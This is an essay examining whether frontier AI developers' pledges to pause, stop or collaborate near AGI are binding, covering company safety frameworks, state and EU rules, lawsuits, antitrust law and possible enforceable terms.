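In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. In June, it offered to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same.

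Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but it was just as good in 2023. A promise to pause unilaterally is easy to keep while the models are weak. It starts to matter when they become dangerous and competitors keep going, and Anthropic cited those competitors as its reason for dropping the promise. The company had hoped that others would adopt similar rules and that governments would make them compulsory. Without that, it may have been better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it under pressure, but doing so makes the next promise harder to believe.

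OpenAI made a similar commitment in its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, which calls for the company to stop developing a model once it reaches a "critical" level of ability in areas such as cyberattack. When GPT-6 Astra approached that level in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. According to Not For Private Gain, it then classed Astra as critical and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before updating the framework with the safeguards such a model was supposed to need. OpenAI had announced new safeguards ten days earlier, but it alone decided when to end the pause.

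In May, OpenAI also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it doesn't follow this framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise to stop development is in the Preparedness Framework but not in the Frontier Governance Framework.

### Why some promises lasted longer

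| Promise | Trigger | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board to control AGI (2014 sale) | Creation of AGI, with no reported definition | DeepMind, which Google owned | Google ended the independence talks in 2021; the board's fate is unknown |
| OpenAI to stop competing and assist (2018) | A safer project close to AGI, perhaps with even odds within two years | Nobody at first; since 2025 two attorneys general, to a limited extent | Still on OpenAI's website in September 2026; never used |
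| Microsoft's rights to end at AGI (2019) | OpenAI's declaration; later a $100 billion profit test, then an expert panel | Microsoft and OpenAI, in court | The companies apparently dropped it in April 2026 |
| Anthropic to pause alone (2023) | Dangerous abilities without matching safeguards | Anthropic's own board | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 |

A promise seems more likely to be kept if an outside party can enforce it and the company can't offer that party something better. Microsoft had the strongest legal position of any party in the table, and it gave up the AGI clause in a deal that suited it. An attorney general can't accept a software licence in return for letting OpenAI disregard its Charter. However, attorneys general have other priorities and may not want to argue in court about which AI laboratory is the most value-aligned.

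Enforcement also works better when somebody has a specific power to use. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release, and that nobody had pushed back. Delaying a release is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race, but the committee did use its authority. The Charter, by contrast, gives no particular person the job of noticing that a rival has come close to AGI.

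A clear trigger can be tested, but a company may abandon it sooner than a vague one that never constrains it. Anthropic's thresholds were specific enough for the company to see that they might soon require it to stop, and it changed the policy. The trigger in OpenAI's Charter is so loose that the company has been able to leave it alone for more than eight years. For a trigger to be both clear and durable, the company must be unable to rewrite it alone when it becomes inconvenient.

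New funding has also weakened these promises. DeepMind secured an ethics board as a condition of its sale, then spent years as a loss-making subsidiary of the company the board was meant to restrain. OpenAI told its early investors that the mission came before profit, but by 2025 the mission took priority only in safety and security decisions. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can now remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its powers afterward.

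The same campaign has asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on its mission whether it still stands by its promise to stop and assist, and how it would carry out the promise. OpenAI could go further by writing the promise into the part of its certificate of incorporation that defines its mission. The California agreement already requires the nonprofit's written approval before the company amends that part, and the nonprofit would probably also have to notify the attorney general. New shareholders would then know about the promise when they bought in, and management couldn't drop it by editing a web page.

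## Do the present calls bind the companies?

None of the calls legally requires a company to share the final steps to AGI or combine its research with a rival's. Some still carry more weight than others, depending mostly on whether the speaker can commit the company and whether anyone outside the company can act if it does nothing.

### From a remark to a law

A remark on a stage has the least force, because it only shows what the speaker thought that day. Hassabis's answer at Davos is one example. Musk's reply to Amodei's September essay, quoted as "Dario is right" in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), has as little force. A signed essay is better evidence of what someone wants, since the author had time to choose the words. A post in a company's name states its policy, though the company can change it with another post. A published safety framework sets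 rules for the company's own staff. A contract gives someone else the right to sue, and a law applies even if the company objects.

| Force | Present calls at this level | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Personal remark | Hassabis on CERN; Amodei at Davos; Legg on slower releases | Nobody |
| Signed essay | Hassabis in July; Pachocki and Amodei in September | Nobody |
| Company post | Anthropic's conditional pledge; OpenAI's support for an international body | Nobody directly |
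| Safety framework | No promise of a joint project | The company, and in some places a regulator |
| Contract | None known | The other party |
| Law | None | Courts and regulators |

Hassabis signed his July essay as chief executive of Google DeepMind, but he published it in his own newsletter and promised nothing on Google's behalf, not even that it would submit its models to the voluntary tests he proposed. He has since given up that job, and he never controlled Alphabet. Pichai runs Alphabet, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes. Hassabis would have to persuade them to give the Gemini models to an international laboratory.

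Constantin quoted a statement that the DeepMind Institute's essays "should not be read as Google's official view". Hassabis and Legg could therefore publish a full plan for a CERN for AGI there without committing Google to any of it.

The firmest new commitment of the year is to let outsiders inspect the companies. In September Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman said the next day that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. This access would be useful in any agreement about the final steps to AGI, but promising it doesn't oblige either company to make one.

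### What Google's own rules require

If Google had decided to share the final stage, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) would be a natural place to say so. The current version dates from April, three months after Davos, and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model might contribute to severe harm unless Google adds protections. Two of them concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. The higher level describes the start of the final stage fairly well, and is far clearer than anything Hassabis has said about when the collaboration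 should begin.

But at that level the framework calls for better security. Google recommends very strong protection for the model's weights and says the whole field would have to adopt it. The framework doesn't require Google to invite other developers in or hand over the model.

Google's framework also contains no clear duty to stop. Google must judge its safeguards adequate before it releases a dangerous model or puts it to risky use internally, but the framework exempts "further development" from this requirement. Further development does depend on the security of the model's weights, but Google can meet that condition either by reaching the recommended security level or by deciding that its existing security is good enough, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

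That option ties Google's standard to its competitors'. For misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, Google may also count a rival's equally capable but badly protected model as a reason to think its own release adds little danger. This is reasonable for any single release, but across the industry it lets one careless company lower the standard for the rest. Hassabis wants a collaboration to end this sort of race.

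Google also aims to "share relevant information" with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It may "consider" telling other organisations. The framework's governance section is three sentences long and names no committee or officer. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk called the April update an improvement overall, but found the governance section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

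In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. A month earlier, Amodei had written that AI's ability to build AI was drastically speeding up progress across the industry. Both could be right about their own companies, but if Google had promised to collaborate once AI sped up its research, it could have said in October that the promise didn't apply yet.

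### What governments have asked for

The closest thing to a general promise to stop is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. That goes further than Google's framework. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments.

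Google agreed in Seoul to publish what its models can and can't do, which was one of the easier promises to keep. Fortune (2025) reported that Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document, apparently breaking that promise. Google replied that the model had been tested before release. A late document is a small matter, but nobody had the power to make Google publish it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding, but its demands are modest. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law sets a level of AI capability at which a company has to stop.

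The European Union comes closer to binding the companies. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to keep developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves and report to the EU's AI Office. The Act allows the European Commission to fine a company or order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

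| Document | Duty to stop | Duty to share | Joint development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | No clear one | An aim to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks | None |
| Seoul commitments | Yes, at thresholds the company sets; no penalty | Information, with governments and the public | None |
| SB 53 | Only if the company's own framework contains one | Published framework and incident reports | Plans for a public computing cluster, with no duty on companies to contribute |
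| RAISE Act | None | Published framework and incident reports | None |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the company finds the risks unacceptable | Reports to the AI Office | None |

The lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois acts seem to know how much their laws leave out. On 3 September they published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which calls on the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with outsiders able to verify it. They would hardly have needed to ask for a framework if their own laws required one. The framework would coordinate a slowdown among companies that remain separate.

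### Who would judge Anthropic's pledge?

In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down or pause if others verifiably do the same. The pledge appeared on the company's own website, so it carries more weight than anything Hassabis has said about CERN. But Anthropic hasn't said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge whether the conditions had been met. For now, Anthropic itself would decide whether its rivals had slowed down enough, and it has strong reasons to distrust them.

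If every condition were met and Anthropic carried on regardless, probably nobody could take it to court for breaking the pledge. No rival has accepted the offer, and no regulator has made it a condition of anything. The embedded evaluators, whose job includes checking that Anthropic keeps its commitments, could tell the public about a broken promise but couldn't make Anthropic keep it.

When Anthropic dropped its older promise to pause alone, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". The June pledge came later, but it fits that description quite well.

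The pledge has since become harder to rely on. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic could still keep its word by slowing down, but a rival considering a full pause would now have good reason to doubt that Anthropic would join.

### Regulators, lawsuits and investors

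A company can get into legal trouble for a statement that misleads people, even if the statement isn't a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

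The FTC can act against deceptive claims, which are those likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The statement "Our evaluators can inspect everything" could be deceptive if it were false. "I would like something like CERN" expresses a wish, and it would be very hard to show that it misled customers into buying a product. Anthropic's pledge falls somewhere between these two examples. If documents showed that the company never meant to slow down, the FTC might have a case, but the usual result is an order to stop making the claim, and the agency couldn't use the case to create a joint laboratory.

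On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

The warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that building the models is an unfair practice, and that they have themselves lost money or property because of it. California's courts have let organisations count staff time diverted to fighting a practice as such a loss, which may help. A complete victory would stop development without putting anything in its place. The suit might also lead executives to say less about risk, because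 company lawyers now have a reason to advise it.

Investors can also use ordinary securities law. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for false or misleading statements in its offering documents. Anthropic has been preparing to go public, which may be why it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Alphabet would probably have to disclose a settled plan to give up Gemini, because the plan would matter so much to its shareholders. Securities law can therefore help reveal whether a company has a real plan, but it protects shareholders, who would mostly sue because a company had given away too much.

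### Could the companies legally combine their research?

Even if the leaders all meant it and wanted to start immediately, their lawyers would probably tell them to wait. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of most such agreements, but they ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a promise among rivals to stop developing products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

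Safety may not work as an antitrust defence. When a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, the court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it caused, and a friendly administration in Washington couldn't stop state attorneys general from suing.

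The legal risk depends on the design. If each company decides independently to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If all of them sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who tests their models and orders pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A formal agreement among the companies is the riskiest design. It would need notice, verification and penalties for cheating to work, but a prosecutor would use those same features to prove that the agreement existed.

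Antitrust law is more favorable to a joint laboratory than to a pause. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of a joint research venture, and partners who notify the government are liable only for actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. But the act generally doesn't protect an agreement that stops the partners from doing their own research outside the venture. Hassabis's idea needs such an agreement, because a collaboration would change very little if its members kept racing outside it. If the companies merged their research divisions outright, they would also have to comply with merger law.

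The exemption would therefore have to cover both pooling the research and ending the members' separate work on AGI. Amodei has asked the US government for a much narrower waiver, which would let competitors discuss safety without governments having to take part. Constantin points out that the EU couldn't easily grant even that, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The only soft protection it has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability standards.

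The US Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into how competitors may collaborate. New guidelines could reassure the companies but wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, since a company that stops because Congress orders it to isn't conspiring with anyone. He also thinks it is the least likely solution in the near term.

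Directors' duties are a smaller obstacle than people sometimes suppose. Alphabet's directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but courts rarely overrule a decision that directors made carefully and honestly. The board could justify joining a project in return for a share of its results, or because an AI disaster might ruin Google too. It would have more trouble justifying a decision to give Gemini away purely for the good of the world. In 2010 the controllers of Craigslist, a classified-ads website, defended a measure against their minority shareholder eBay by appealing to the site's public-spirited culture, and a Delaware court rejected that argument.

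Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom, since both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. They could join a project even if it cost their shareholders a great deal. But they have no legal duty to join, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance the two.

### What the companies have done since

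Hassabis wrote in July that people could deal with the technical risks of AI only if they gave themselves "the time and space to get this next crucial step right". He added that they weren't doing that. Google later released Gemini 4, including a version on 28 October that *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented as the company's strongest model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, two months after its chief executive wrote that the industry must slow down.

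A company can slow down and still release new models, because pacing, as Amodei describes it, doesn't mean halting training. But he gave no starting speed or target, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has slowed. METR's November figures on the length of tasks AI can complete did not yet show a slowdown.

Spending shows no sign of restraint either. Two weeks after Davos, Alphabet told investors that it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, about twice as much as the year before. In August, weeks after signing *Pacing the Frontier*, Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind linked AI spending to machines that improve themselves, as Constantin noted. The two aren't strictly contradictory, because anyone who expects such machines might want both the computers and a way to slow development.

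Axios reported that Alex Bores described OpenAI's lobbying against compulsory audits as part of "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI answered that it was developing safeguards no government yet required, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. But its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said it didn't have such a policy yet and called this "the big issue".

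Anthropic's record on legislation is better. In November, Amodei outlined a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The proposal doesn't include a joint project, but it would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals and is by far the most binding measure any of these leaders has called for.

OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack showed that a company can slow down for a while. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes in pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

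Some critics conclude that the leaders don't mean what they say, and warnings that a product could transform the world do help to sell it. Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June essay was "a genuine call to slow down", and said that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that Anthropic was also telling investors about a $30 trillion market at the time.

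The companies reply that none of them can usefully stop alone. Anthropic said this when it withdrew its earlier promise, and Hassabis said it at Davos. It is a good argument against stopping unilaterally, at least for a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals.

A company has much less excuse for leaving a conditional promise vague than an unconditional one. A promise to join if the others join requires nothing of a company until they do, so a company that meant it could write it down precisely today, specifying what would trigger the promise and who would decide whether that had happened. Competition law partly excuses the vagueness, because exchanging precise promises with rivals might itself be illegal. But a company can make a promise to a government or its own shareholders with much less risk. As far as is publicly known, neither Google nor any other developer has made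 such a precise promise about a joint final stage.

### Terms that would bind

Google could begin with a resolution of Alphabet's board. The resolution might use the higher research threshold in Google's own framework as the trigger and name an outside evaluator to decide when a model had reached it. Within 30 days of that decision, Google would stop training more capable models and offer its weights, staff and computers to a joint project, provided that named rivals did the same. Because the board could repeal the resolution, it would need to require long public notice before any repeal. The resolution would still commit the people who control Gemini, which none of Hassabis's remarks has done.

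Anthropic could act more quickly by copying the June pledge into its SB 53 compliance framework, which is separate from its voluntary safety policy. The pledge would need to specify what triggers it and who decides whether the trigger has been met. California's attorney general could then enforce it by seeking a penalty if Anthropic broke it, though a $1 million fine would be small for a company worth close to $1 trillion, and the law allows Anthropic to rewrite the framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

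A contract could be far stronger. Each developer would sign with a government, or with the joint project once it existed. If developers signed only with each other, they could later agree to drop the deal, as Microsoft and OpenAI apparently did with their AGI clause. The contract would name the trigger, the evaluator and everything the company had to hand over. It would also let a court order the handover rather than just damages, which a company with AGI could easily afford. Each company could also leave a very large deposit with a neutral party and forfeit it if it broke the contract.

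Congress could do all of this with one statute that forbids any company to train models above a set level outside the joint project, exempts the project from competition law and gives inspectors the right to enter data centres. If the statute forced companies to surrender their models, the government would probably owe them compensation under the Constitution, and the amount could be enormous. An American law would also leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. The two countries could instead pass matching laws, each taking effect only when the other did.
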